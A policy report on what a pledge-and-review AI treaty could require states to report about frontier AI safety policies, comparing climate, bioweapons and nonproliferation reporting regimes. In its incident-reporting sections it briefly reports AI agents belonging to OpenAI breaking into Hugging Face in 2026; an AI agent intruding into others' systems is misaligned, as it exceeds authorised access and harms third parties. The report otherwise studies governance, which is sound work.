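# What a treaty could require states to report about their frontier AI safety policies

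## What a treaty built on self-set AI safety policies would ask states to report

A frontier AI safety policy is the set of laws, agreements and practices a government uses to handle the dangers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Some governments have passed statutes, some rely on voluntary arrangements with frontier developers (the companies that train such models), and many have no policy at all. A treaty could try to replace these differing approaches with one negotiated set of rules, or it could let each state set its own policy and require it only to describe that policy to the other parties, in a common form and on a regular schedule. Under the second kind of treaty, the document a state submits would be its national statement, and each fact that every state must include would be a mandatory information element. No such treaty exists, and anyone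 who drafts one will have to decide which facts to make mandatory.

Here are two national statements, both invented:

> State A: The government is committed to rigorous testing of advanced models, in close partnership with industry, so that citizens can use AI with confidence.

> State B: The government puts the safety of its people first and ensures rigorous testing of advanced models, under the guidance of the responsible departments.

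A reader who compares these learns that both governments favour testing, but not which models count as advanced, who tests them or for what dangers, whether a developer may refuse, whether testing comes before or after release, or whether any of it has started.

Suppose that State A has letters of agreement with two companies, which let a government institute examine their newest models shortly before release. Either company can walk away, and a third developer in the same country never signed. State B has a statute. It covers every model above a fixed amount of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, measured in FLOP), and a ministry can hold back a release. These policies are about as far apart as two testing policies can be, yet either government could have put its name to either statement. Six plain questions would have brought the difference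 out:

| Question | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Which models do the rules cover? | None by law; two companies' newest models by agreement | Every model above 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Which public body is responsible? | A research institute with no legal powers | A ministry that can block a release |
| How must developers assess risks? | No rule | In writing, for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks |
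| Who tests before release? | The institute, if the company agrees | An outside evaluator that the ministry approves |
| When did this start? | 2025 | The law applies now; the first tests fall due in 2027 |
| When will the statement change? | No date | Every two years, and after any serious incident |

State A filled in its column without changing its policy. Several of its answers are nil returns, explicit statements that it has no rule or no date under that heading, and these are as informative as State B's answers. The 10²⁶ FLOP line is a coverage threshold, the level of compute, revenue, capability or some other measure above which a state's rules apply. State B's ministry is a competent authority, a public body with legal power to apply the rules. State A has no such body. State B's promise to revise its statement after a serious incident is a trigger-based update, which is due when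 a named event happens, regardless of the regular schedule.

The six questions still leave gaps. Neither column covers internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside its own organisation, which can last for months before the developer releases the model to the public, if it ever does.

### Pledge-and-review

Scholars of international law use the term pledge-and-review for a treaty that lets states set their own commitments but requires them to submit those commitments for regular review. Each government must submit its pledge by a fixed date. Other governments, a secretariat or a panel of experts then read it and comment. Some years later the government must submit a new pledge, which is usually expected to go further than the old one.

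The best-known case is the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change. Its predecessor, the Kyoto Protocol, bound participants to emissions targets they negotiated together. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* argues that this probably kept out some large polluters, including the United States. Under the Paris Agreement, each government must set and submit its own target, and its later targets should be stronger, but it has no legal duty to meet them. More than 190 parties have joined.

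That breadth has well-known drawbacks. A government that expects no penalty can pledge very little or something impossible. Other governments may keep quiet to avoid drawing attention to their own record. The essay in Harvard International Review sets out all these criticisms and adds that global temperatures have continued to rise.

A list of mandatory facts answers only part of this. It can make a weak policy easy to recognise, though not stronger. Pledge-and-review depends on that recognition because its only sanction is the opinion of other governments and the public. If pledges come in the form that States A and B chose, nobody can form much of an opinion. The information rules therefore matter more in this design than in a treaty with negotiated standards, where the standards are the main constraint on states' policies.

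Reporting rules matter more for AI than for climate because AI safety policy has no common unit of measurement. Emissions can be measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the negotiators of the Paris Agreement still added a rule on the information that governments must supply with their targets. Readers of national statements on AI safety policy can only compare descriptions, so the descriptions need to cover the same topics.

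Some argue that the useful lesson for AI from climate diplomacy is to create a scientific body, not a treaty. Harvard International Review found in early 2025 that most experts who compared AI with climate diplomacy wanted a counterpart to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The United Nations now has a similar body, a 40-member scientific panel that presented its first report in July 2026, with findings on where AI is heading and what harm it may do (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Its co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. The panel plans a brief on how well governance instruments work, which will be hard to write without comparable facts about what those instruments are. The panel therefore seems more likely to need national statements than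 to replace them.

### A duty to have a policy and a duty to describe one

The difference between the two duties comes down to drafting. Compare these clauses:

> Each party shall require developers to test frontier models before release.

> Each party shall state whether it requires developers to test frontier models before release and, if so, which models must be tested and who tests them.

State A would breach the clause on requiring tests from the day it joined, so it would have to pass a law first or stay out. It would comply with the clause on stating the facts by writing "no requirement". State B already meets the duty to require tests, but it would breach the duty to state the facts if it did not disclose who its evaluators were, however good its testing was. A perfect reporting record is therefore evidence that outsiders can find out what a country does about the safety of its models,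 but not that the models are safe.

A list of specific questions lets a state set its own policy, without negotiating its content, and still owe the other parties something definite. A commitment to "rigorous testing" is very hard to breach, but a state that must say which body can block a release, or that none can, breaches that duty if it stays silent or evades the question. A false answer is also a breach, though the list of questions does not solve the problem of detecting it.

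A duty to describe is not perfectly neutral, though, because a government that has to write "none" under many headings, in a public document published alongside its neighbours', will feel some pressure to have something to write. Supporters of pledge-and-review count on that pressure. Governments that dislike it will anticipate it, and they will probably fight over the list of questions almost as hard as they would have fought over rules.

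### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

In the autumn of 2026, governments signed texts about frontier AI. None is a treaty, and none requires a state to describe its own policy.

On 21 September, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the President of the European Commission issued a joint appeal, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The appeal called on companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with independent evaluation and mandatory testing for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before deployment. It called on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and on members of the United Nations to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states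 when models cross capability thresholds. The demand for mandatory testing was addressed to companies, which cannot impose a legal duty on themselves, and the appeal did not specify who would impose it.

By the next day, 21 countries had joined the list, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not.

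Seven weeks later, on 9 November, three of those six (France, Japan and the United Kingdom) signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Government of the Netherlands has published. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone also signed, as did nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The list of signatories does not include the United States, China, South Korea, Germany, the European Union or Google. Only five countries signed both the September appeal and the Paris text.

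In their one promise that bears directly on reporting, the Paris signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations "in a standardized format to ensure comparability" and to set up a public repository. The repository could hold risk assessments, benchmarking tools, stress-test results and protocols for red-teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses. This comes closer to a common reporting form than any other diplomatic text of 2026. But the findings would be about models, so a reader could learn how a model behaved without learning whether any government had required the test or could have acted on a bad result. The signatories also did not specify the format, when publication starts or who decides which findings are sensitive.

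In another passage of the Declaration, the signatories committed to comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, but they attached no list of those authorities. A company in one signatory country therefore has to work out for itself whose standards count in another. A one-line national statement from each government, naming its authorities, would resolve this.

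Some of the technical groundwork for comparison is in place. The signatories pointed to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public institutes that test AI models. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In July the network completed its first guidance on best practice, which covers how to evaluate a model but not what a government must do with the result.

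The British government wants to go further in 2027, when it holds the presidency of the G20, the forum of the largest economies. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). In paraphrase:

- AI does what people intend, and people can notice when it goes wrong and intervene.
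- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks they know of, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
- The public can trust that AI serves good ends such as science and medicine, and that malicious users cannot get hold of it.

The four guardrails describe results, so two governments could endorse all of them in good faith and still have policies with nothing in common, as States A and B did with "rigorous testing". The guardrails on openness and independent checks would be the easiest to turn into questions, because a government either gives outside experts a right of access or does not.

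The same announcement included a promise that the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026) lists the leaders' meeting for 14 and 15 December. As of 5 December the Institute had apparently not published the details. The closest thing to a preview is the Institute's post of 12 October, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which describes early work with industry on practices that might later feed into formal standards. The Institute wrote there that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. If the standards follow that approach, they will be guidance for companies and will not settle what obligations states have to one another.

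American policy is the largest obstacle. On 1 September, before a G20 meeting in North Carolina, a White House official said the United States would press members not to create new AI oversight bodies. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, points out that the United States was objecting to the existence of institutions that could write rules, not proposing rules of its own. She also notes that the G20 cannot compel anyone, although governments cite its agreed language when they act at home.

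A reporting treaty is less exposed to this objection than most alternatives. It needs somewhere to file the statements, and an existing organisation could do that. It would not need an inspectorate or a body with power to write rules. Whether that would satisfy Washington is unknown, and there is no sign so far that anybody has asked.

China is building its own institution. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed an agreement in July to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, with a provisional seat in Shanghai. Krasodomski (2026) concludes in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that the British plan needs both the United States and China on board. Pledge-and-review is attractive here because neither country would have to adopt the other's rules or admit that they are better.

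The United States and China also belong to the United Nations, which has begun its own talks on AI. All 193 member states met in Geneva in July for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. A second session follows in New York in May 2027, the last that the General Assembly has so far mandated. In the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. This matters for drafting a treaty because many of the states that would have to fill in the form have few officials who could do it, so each extra question would burden them more than it would the United States or the European Union.

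### Five regimes as running examples

Five jurisdictions supply most of the evidence on what a state could actually answer.

The European Union has the most detailed binding law, the AI Act, which includes specific duties for providers of the most capable general-purpose models.

The United States has a voluntary federal framework and binding state laws. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before a release and, as Tanner and colleagues stress, expressly rules out mandatory licensing. California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in 2025. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect how the state implements it to influence policy well beyond California. New York has the RAISE Act.

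China has no single AI statute. Its ministries regulate particular kinds of AI service through administrative measures and require many providers to register before offering a service to the public.

South Korea has applied a general law, the AI Basic Act, since January 2026, with additional safety duties for the largest models.

The United Kingdom has a well-regarded testing body, the AI Security Institute, but no frontier AI statute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that the institute cannot compel a company to share a model and relies on goodwill. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists this among the gaps in British rules, along with the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of a power to stop dangerous development.

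| | Signed the September Call for Control | Signed the Paris Declaration | Belongs to the evaluation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes, through the Commission President | No | Yes |
| United States | No | No | Yes |
| China | No | No | No |
| South Korea | No | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | No | Yes | Yes |

None of the five signed both texts, and three signed neither. A list of questions that only like-minded governments could answer would miss most of the places where companies train frontier models. The five also differ in legal form, so it is hard to write a question that works for all of them. "Which law requires testing?" suits the European Union. But the United Kingdom would answer only "none", even though testing goes on there every month, and the US federal government's answer would leave out California and New York.

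### What published proposals contain

No published proposal appears to give a full list of what states would report, though several address related questions. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews earlier initiatives, finds that many rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles, and recommends a treaty with a negotiated compute threshold that would be the same for everyone. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, open for signature since 2024, is legally binding, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and critics object to its exceptions for private and military activities.

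Pearls and Irritations' *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* comes nearest to a treaty built on self-set policies, at least in its title. It proposes common definitions of frontier models, thresholds for closer scrutiny, mandatory incident reporting, shared evaluation standards, protection of model weights (the files that hold a trained model), rules for sensitive sectors and independent testing of dangerous systems. It borrows evolving commitments from the Paris Agreement and verification from nuclear arms control, on the grounds that testing and limits have to supplement trust where it is weak. Nearly all the proposed measures are rules that states would have to adopt in common, whereas the Paris Agreement lets states choose their own.

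Most of these rules can be turned into reporting requirements. Instead of agreeing to common rules, each state would report its own definition of a frontier model, its own threshold or the fact that it has none, and whether developers must report incidents, to whom and how fast. A drafter could write a hundred such questions in an afternoon, but most governments could not answer that many carefully.

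## Testing whether an element allows comparison or only adds paperwork

To get from a hundred possible questions to a handful, a drafter has to know who will read the answers and what they will do with them. National statements would have at least four kinds of reader, each with a decision to make:

- Another government has to decide whether to accept State B's test results for a model or repeat the tests itself.
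- The treaty's secretariat has to decide which governments to offer help, perhaps with drafting a law or training evaluators.
- A developer that works in several countries has to decide where to file papers before a launch, and how early.
- A researcher who wants to know whether mandatory testing delays more releases than voluntary testing has to decide which countries belong in which group.

If the drafters have no particular reader in mind, the people who fill in the form will pick their own. This happened with the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, through which companies voluntarily describe how they manage AI risks. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs it. The OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework* summarises interviews with 11 of the first 19 participants, which identified five different audiences, including international bodies and policymakers. A company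 that wants diplomats to notice it will answer a question differently from one that wants to reassure a customer.

### Six questions for choosing an element

No existing treaty supplies a ready-made test for this choice, so the test below is this report's own synthesis. It starts with what the four readers need to make decisions, then adds what a government needs in order to answer.

1. Would states with different policies give different answers?
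2. Can a reader line up the answers in a common unit or in fixed categories?
3. Can an outsider check them?
4. Would at least one reader decide differently because of the answer?
5. Can a state with any policy, or none, answer truthfully?
6. What does answering cost?

A question helps compare states only when their answers differ. Suppose that 100 states, which form 4,950 possible pairs, answer a yes-or-no question. If 95 answer yes and 5 answer no, the question separates 95 × 5 = 475 pairs, or about one in ten. An even split would separate 2,500 pairs, about half, and a question with four equally common answers would separate 3,750. This count is only a first filter, because a lopsided question can still be worth asking if the five unusual states are the ones where companies train frontier models.

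The elements that are easiest to check are often the least useful. Anyone can read a statute and confirm that it requires testing, but it takes far more work to find out whether the testing is any good, which is what another government most wants to know. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a similar trade-off in the conditions under which states might loosen a cap on AI training. The more clearly everyone can see that states have met a condition, the less accurately it tends to track the risk.

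Some of the six questions matter more than others. If every state would give the same answer, or no reader would act on it, the element is paperwork, however easy it is to report. If some states cannot answer truthfully, or nobody can compare the answers, the drafter should reword the element and test it again. An element that is hard to report or check may still be worth including if the information is important, though the difficulty counts against it.

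A drafter could ask states, "Within how many days must a developer report a serious AI incident to a public body?" The British government would answer "no requirement", while California and the European Union, which have reporting duties, would give a number. A reader can check that number against the published rules, a developer needs it to plan its response to an incident, and an official who knows the law can supply it in minutes. Answers to a broader question, such as "How does the government make sure that it learns of serious AI incidents?", would be harder to compare, because every government can reply that it works closely with industry.

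The second question passes on all six counts but omits an important detail, the threshold above which incidents must be reported. In 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recounts that OpenAI notified the European authorities, but Californian officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. Comparing only the deadlines would not have revealed this difference. Drafters can therefore use the test to remove bad questions, but they need another way to find good questions that are missing.

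### Three reporting regimes and how many took part

The Hiroshima framework grew out of a voluntary code of conduct that the G7 adopted for AI developers in 2023. The first version of the OECD's form had 39 open questions under seven headings and no page limit. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* gives a total of 25 reports for the first round. Nobody had to file one, so there is no true response rate. The nearest substitute is the rate among the 17 organisations on the task force that helped to develop the framework, fewer than half of which reported. That figure comes from *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a review by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) of the 24 reports that had arrived by late November 2025.

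When the OECD launched a revised version in May 2026, it listed more than 50 organisations that had pledged to use it (OECD, 2026). *Inside AI risk management*, which the OECD published in November, draws on 31 reports submitted between June and September. Even if all 31 came from organisations on the list, a large minority of those listed had not yet kept their pledge.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but has no inspectorate. In 1986 its parties agreed to exchange information every year to reduce suspicion. The six current forms cover laboratories and biodefence programmes, disease outbreaks, scientific publications, legislation, past weapons programmes and vaccine plants. A government can easily file a nil return by ticking "Nothing to declare" for any of them on a cover page. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence-building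 measures*, interviewed 53 diplomats and independent experts in 2023 and early 2024. They note that until 2021 no more than half the parties sent a return in any year. As of September 2025, the record was 113 returns out of a possible 189, according to a background paper that the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2025) prepared for a UN conference.

In 2004, UN Security Council resolution 1540 obliged all states to have laws that keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state groups. The Council's 1540 Committee keeps a large grid, called a matrix, for each country. According to the Committee's *1540 Matrices*, the fields correspond to elements of the resolution's requirements, and the Committee itself records each state's measures in them. It relies mainly on governments' reports, supplemented with other official information. The Committee's *Review of the implementation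 of resolution 1540 (2004) for 2015* counted 17 states that had yet to report, which means that the other 176, or 91% of UN members, had reported at least once in eleven years.

| | Hiroshima framework | Biological Weapons Convention | Resolution 1540 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who fills in the form | Companies | Governments | A committee, mainly from governments' reports |
| Form of the questions | 39 open questions; since 2026, some tick-boxes with free text | Six forms and a cover page for nil returns | Fixed fields for each element of the resolution |
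| Response | 25 reports in the first round, 31 from June to September 2026 | Never above half of parties until 2021; at most 113 returns in a year | 176 of 193 states at least once by 2015 |
| Easiest to compare | Tick-box answers | Nil returns, lists of laws and laboratories | Whether a state has a recorded measure in a field |
| Hardest to compare | Answers to "Does your organization do X?" | Programmes that depend on each state's idea of biodefence | How well the measures work |

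The response figures measure different things. A government that reported only once, in 2005, counts towards the 91% for resolution 1540, but would count towards the Biological Weapons Convention's annual figures only for that year. The legal basis for reporting also differs. Parties to the Convention still disagree about whether they have to submit reports at all, because the duty comes from review conference decisions, not the treaty itself. Putting the mandatory information elements in the text of an AI treaty would at least avoid that dispute.

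### Which questions drew real answers

Nobody seems to have counted how many answers to each question are comparable in any of the three regimes. The evidence comes mostly from reviewers who read the reports and officials who compile them, along with a few useful totals.

Questions that amount to "Does your organization do X?" fail this test most clearly. Many of the Hiroshima questions took this form, and Bogen and colleagues found that they drew general answers. On privacy, for example, companies tended to write that they had policies and practices, but few explained how they obscured personal details in training data or kept a model from disclosing what it had learned from users' prompts. Questions about who is accountable for risk drew even worse answers. Companies described attack exercises and safety evaluations but rarely gave an error rate or a benchmark score, and most did not separate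 measures already in use from those they were planning or trying out.

A government can just as easily give an uninformative yes to such a question. A state with a statute and a state with only one concerned official could both answer yes to "Does your government assess the risks of frontier models?"

Besides using vague wording, the companies described different things. Thirteen of the 24 reported on company-wide practice, ten mixed that with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about specific models. Eight wrote as developers of AI and six as users of other companies' systems, while the rest took a mixture of approaches. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. About a third relied heavily on links to other documents, and about a third answered some questions by referring to their own earlier answers. These differences would have prevented comparison even if every report had been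 candid. Governments' reports would be similarly hard to compare if some described federal law and others state law, or some described bills and others acts. A drafter can prevent much of this confusion by specifying in advance what each answer must describe.

Some of the developers under the heaviest public scrutiny gave short answers and linked to documents they had already published, although they had the means to say more. Many smaller developers wrote in detail about risk assessment and testing but had little to report on governance. Lack of staff therefore does not explain the vagueness. A treaty secretariat should expect similar short answers and links from large governments that already publish a lot online. A ministry can change a linked page after it files the statement, so the answer belongs in the form itself.

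Fixed categories help with several of these problems. In the 2026 version of the Hiroshima form, the OECD combined tick-boxes with free text on several questions, so that readers could count how many organisations report a practice and see how each carries it out. It also separated model developers, application developers and organisations that only use AI, so that each could concentrate on the questions that fit its role. The OECD plans a fuller analysis of the reports it receives by 15 January 2027, which should give the first good evidence of how much the tick-boxes improved comparison.

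Ticked boxes, numbers and the names of public bodies also need little translation. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention may file their returns in any of the six official UN languages, and for most of the Convention's history nobody translated them. An interviewee of Shearer and colleagues recalled an estimate of about US$1 million a year for translating them by hand, nearly half of the Convention's annual budget. Machine translation has since made this cheaper, but officials are understandably nervous about unofficial translations of sentences that may be used to support an accusation.

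However, a fixed category can become outdated. The Convention's parties last revised their forms in 2011, and the forms still largely reflect the biology of the 1980s. Several interviewees pointed out that governments declare their highest-containment laboratories, while scientists can do much of the worrying research in less secure ones that the forms may miss. The number of highest-containment laboratories is easy to compare and fairly easy to check, but it has become a poorer guide to what a country can do. AI is changing faster than biology did, so an AI treaty would need a way to revise its categories that is easier than reaching consensus at a review conference.

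Lists of laws have a different weakness. They are comparable, and anyone with access to the statute book can check them, but interviewees thought an account of how a government applies its laws would give more confidence than the present lists do. The 1540 Committee measured progress in 2015 partly by the number of legally binding measures in its matrices. The count helps identify states with no law on a subject, but it is much less useful for comparing states that have laws, since a state with one enforced statute may be better placed than a state with six that officials ignore.

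Reports can also be hard to compare even when no state means to mislead. Governments differ over what counts as biodefence, and key terms change meaning in translation, so two states can describe the same kind of programme differently or leave it out. The terms "frontier model" and "serious incident" would cause the same problem.

### Who can check, and who reads

Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention filed 104 returns in 2023, of which 31 were public. Other governments could read and check the rest, but companies and researchers could not. The same restriction in an AI treaty would exclude two of the four kinds of reader it ought to serve. Shearer and colleagues heard that some states may not know their returns are restricted, because they chose that setting years ago and never revisited it. Making publication the default, and letting states withhold particular answers, would avoid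 this.

Hardly anybody analyses the returns that are available. The Convention's support unit publishes participation statistics but has neither the mandate nor the staff to study the contents. In 2022 the parties agreed to expand it from three staff to four. Shearer and colleagues could not determine how much governments use the data. Awareness of the Hiroshima framework is also uneven. About half of the 110 people in the AI field who answered a survey by Bogen and colleagues were familiar with it but did not know it in detail.

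These findings bear most directly on whether a reader would decide differently, which is the easiest of the six questions to skip. Drafters tend to ask for whatever sounds relevant and leave others to find a use for it. Governments notice this and put less effort into their next return. Some of the people Shearer and colleagues interviewed described a cycle in which a poor opinion of the returns lowers participation, which in turn makes the returns less valuable.

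The 1540 Committee has a more definite use for its matrices, which are meant to help it arrange technical assistance and talk with governments about what they have done. It states expressly that they are not a tool for measuring compliance. The Committee also does work that the other two regimes leave to the respondent. From 2014 to 2016, it reviewed the data for all 193 states with a group of experts, sent each government its revised matrix for comment and then approved the final versions for publication, according to its background paper for its 2016 review. Even the 17 states that had never submitted a report had a matrix.

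An AI treaty could copy this. A secretariat would draft each country's answers from published law, and the government would correct them. Small states would have less to do, and the same staff would apply the same categories to everyone. The secretariat would need more than four people, though, and some governments would object to an international official deciding which category they belong in.

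### What it costs to answer

Figures that the BWC Implementation Support Unit compiled for the Middle East suggest that participation falls quickly as states are asked to do more. Of the nineteen states in the region that belong to the Convention, eighteen have given the unit details of a national contact point. By 12 September 2025, twelve had filed that year's return. Only two reported on their own compliance at the 2022 review conference.

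These three requests differ in more than the effort they require. A government names a contact point once but must file a return every year, and a compliance report is politically delicate as well as long. Still, the order is what one would expect if effort matters, which suggests that a ministry with two AI officials may not produce long written answers.

Officials who prepare the returns say the first is the hardest, because somebody has to find out which ministries, laboratories and companies hold the information. After that they can update last year's version. Of 128 states that filed their first return in 2020 or earlier, 88 took part in at least half of the years that followed. Part of this may be self-selection, since governments that start filing are probably keener than those that do not. But the record still supports spending a secretariat's money on first-time filers and keeping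 the questions stable. Some delegations favour letting a new participant begin with a single form and add others later.

The same few people often complete the reports for several treaties. Interviewees complained of fatigue from overlapping reports on biological security, including those under resolution 1540, and warned that any addition to the forms could reduce participation. An extra question in an AI treaty therefore takes time to answer and may also reduce the number of answers to the other questions.

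### The objection from supporters of compute caps

Some people who worry most about advanced AI would regard reporting on safety policies as a distraction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Because the parties would not trust each other, the coalition would track AI chips, send inspectors to monitor how operators use them, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. The aim is to prevent the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until it can be developed safely.

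From this point of view, requiring states to describe their policies does not reduce the danger. A government can truthfully report that its companies may train whatever they like. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody, including regulators and international standards bodies, yet knows how to align such systems with human values, so even diligent national policies would not be enough. *International Agreements on AI Safety* adds that competition between states could lead them to neglect safety unless they work together. Comparing policies might even intensify that competition if it shows a government that its rival has looser rules.

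The history of the Biological Weapons Convention supports the objection. Parties have exchanged returns since 1987, but Shearer and colleagues conclude that these have made no meaningful difference to confidence in compliance. Their interviewees thought governments were unlikely to disclose anything incriminating. In AI, several jurisdictions already required developers to report incidents in 2026, but GovAI found that the public learned of the year's serious cases from other sources, such as independent research, voluntary announcements and the companies that AI agents had broken into.

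Neither case matches national statements exactly. The Convention's returns are meant to assure readers that a country has no secret weapons programme, and a country that had one would hide it. A national statement on AI would mostly contain facts about laws and public bodies, which are much harder to hide. GovAI's evidence concerns what companies report about events, but a state may describe its incident rules accurately even if those rules detect very few incidents. The objection is strongest against proposals to use reporting instead of limits.

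Supporters of reporting can reply that comparison exposes gaps and helps prepare for later limits. There is decent evidence that it exposes gaps. Numerous delegations told Shearer and colleagues that compiling a return helped them understand their own biosecurity systems, and it can also show a government what it lacks compared with others. Companies in the Hiroshima process reported gains in internal capacity and coordination, according to *Reporting Framework* by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Reports can also get better with practice, though the evidence here is only a survey of opinion. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, asked 32 respondents about the national reports that parties to a treaty, apparently the Convention on Nuclear Safety, prepare for their review meetings. Twenty-four said the quality had improved over ten years, three saw little change, five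 did not know and none thought it had worsened.

There is much less evidence that reporting leads to limits. Some experts have argued that the poor quality of the Convention's early returns gave its parties an extra reason to negotiate a binding protocol with verification. But those negotiations failed, and governments went back to arguing about the returns. They were still divided in 2025. According to CBW Events, which follows the Convention's meetings, some parties see voluntary transparency measures as a distraction from formal verification, while others see them as a way to test ideas for it. After almost forty years, the record does not settle which view is right.

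Caps also face a political problem. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the will to adopt their agreement does not exist, and they suggest reaching it in stages. The proposals that *International Agreements on AI Safety* reviews put the line for international regulation anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range, so even advocates of limits would have much to negotiate among themselves. A cap would also still require information that other states can see. Finke assumes that the great powers cannot switch off each other's AI development, and concludes that the main reason to honour a cap in that case would be the damage to a violator's reputation.

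The reply is weakest on timing. It took more than thirty years for over half of the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention to submit returns, and Scher and colleagues think that superintelligence could arrive soon. If they are right, a reporting treaty that developed as slowly would lay the groundwork for limits only after the danger had arrived. Drafters can shorten the delay by keeping the first form short and favouring facts that a later limit would require anyway, such as the unit each state uses to measure a training run.

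## Wording a question so that it requires an answer but not a policy

After making a short list of facts to ask for, a drafter still has to word the questions so that every state must answer but none must change its policy. Climate negotiators spent three years on the same problem. Article 4.8 of the Paris Agreement requires each government to supply the information that others need to understand its pledge, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), but leaves the details to later decisions. The parties settled most of those details in December 2018 in decision 4/CMA.1. The text is in *Further guidance in relation to the mitigation section of decision 1/CP.21* (2018), from the UN climate convention (UNFCCC), whose secretariat also serves the Paris Agreement.

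Under paragraph 7 of the decision, parties "shall provide" the information listed in Annex I "as applicable to their nationally determined contributions" for their second and later pledges. For first pledges, the decision only "strongly encourages" this. Under the much weaker 2015 wording, the information "may include, as appropriate," items under the same seven headings. *Technical Details*, a World Resources Institute guide, sets the two versions side by side and notes that the parties added detail under every heading.

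| Heading in Annex I | What a party must state | Counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reference point | The starting year, the indicator and its value that year, the target as a number, the data sources, and when the party may update these values | None for the year or the indicator; the rule on updates resembles a trigger-based update |
| 2. Time frame | Start and end dates, and whether the target covers one year or several | Close: when rules take effect |
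| 3. Scope and coverage | A description of the target, and the sectors and gases it covers | Close: which models and developers the rules cover |
| 4. Planning process | Domestic institutions, public participation, national circumstances, and use of the global stocktake (a five-yearly review of collective progress) | Partial: the responsible agencies, although Annex I is about preparing the pledge, not enforcing it |
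| 5. Assumptions and methods | How the party estimates and counts emissions | Partial: how developers must assess risks or count training compute |
| 6. Fairness and ambition | How the party considers its pledge fair and ambitious | Easy to ask, very hard to compare |
| 7. Contribution to the treaty's objective | How the pledge helps to achieve it | Only if the AI treaty has a fairly specific objective |

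Pre-deployment testing has no counterpart in Annex I, so a drafter has to write those questions from scratch.

The first heading transfers worst to AI. A base year works for climate because a government can count its past emissions, convert methane and other gases into tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, and promise a percentage cut. Because tonnes can also be added across countries, UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025) could combine 64 new pledges and project that those countries' emissions in 2035 would be about 17% (range 11 to 24%) below the 2019 level.

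No government can say how dangerous its frontier models were in 2024, so none can promise to halve the danger by 2030. Training compute can be measured, but it is an input to a model rather than a measure of its danger, and as methods improve, the same number of FLOP produces more capability each year. Countries' compute thresholds also can't be meaningfully added together, such as 10²⁵ FLOP in one country and 10²⁶ in another. Counting serious incidents doesn't solve the problem, because a government that introduces a reporting duty will probably record more of them and look worse than a neighbour without one.

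Under Annex I, a party whose pledge consists of policies and has no numerical indicator supplies "other relevant information" instead. Nearly every state in an AI treaty would be in that position, so the drafter has to spell out what is relevant.

### Where governments drew the line

The Paris parties negotiated over two lists, one of the information a party must give about its pledge and the other of "features". That word has no official definition, but most people take it to mean the characteristics a pledge should have, according to *Features and Normative Requirements for Nationally Determined Contributions*, a paper by the American climate think tank C2ES. A duty to state which gases a pledge covers belongs on the information list, while a duty to cover all gases would be a feature.

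The parties agreed on the information but not on the features. Third World Network's *Katowice Update No. 14* (2018) reports that the only feature everyone accepted was that a pledge is nationally determined. The parties put off the rest until 2024, and then until 2026. They failed again to agree at the climate talks in Antalya in November 2026, so the item passes automatically to the next session (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026, *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*). This is probably the best available evidence that governments will accept a binding duty to describe a policy while refusing rules on what the policy contains.

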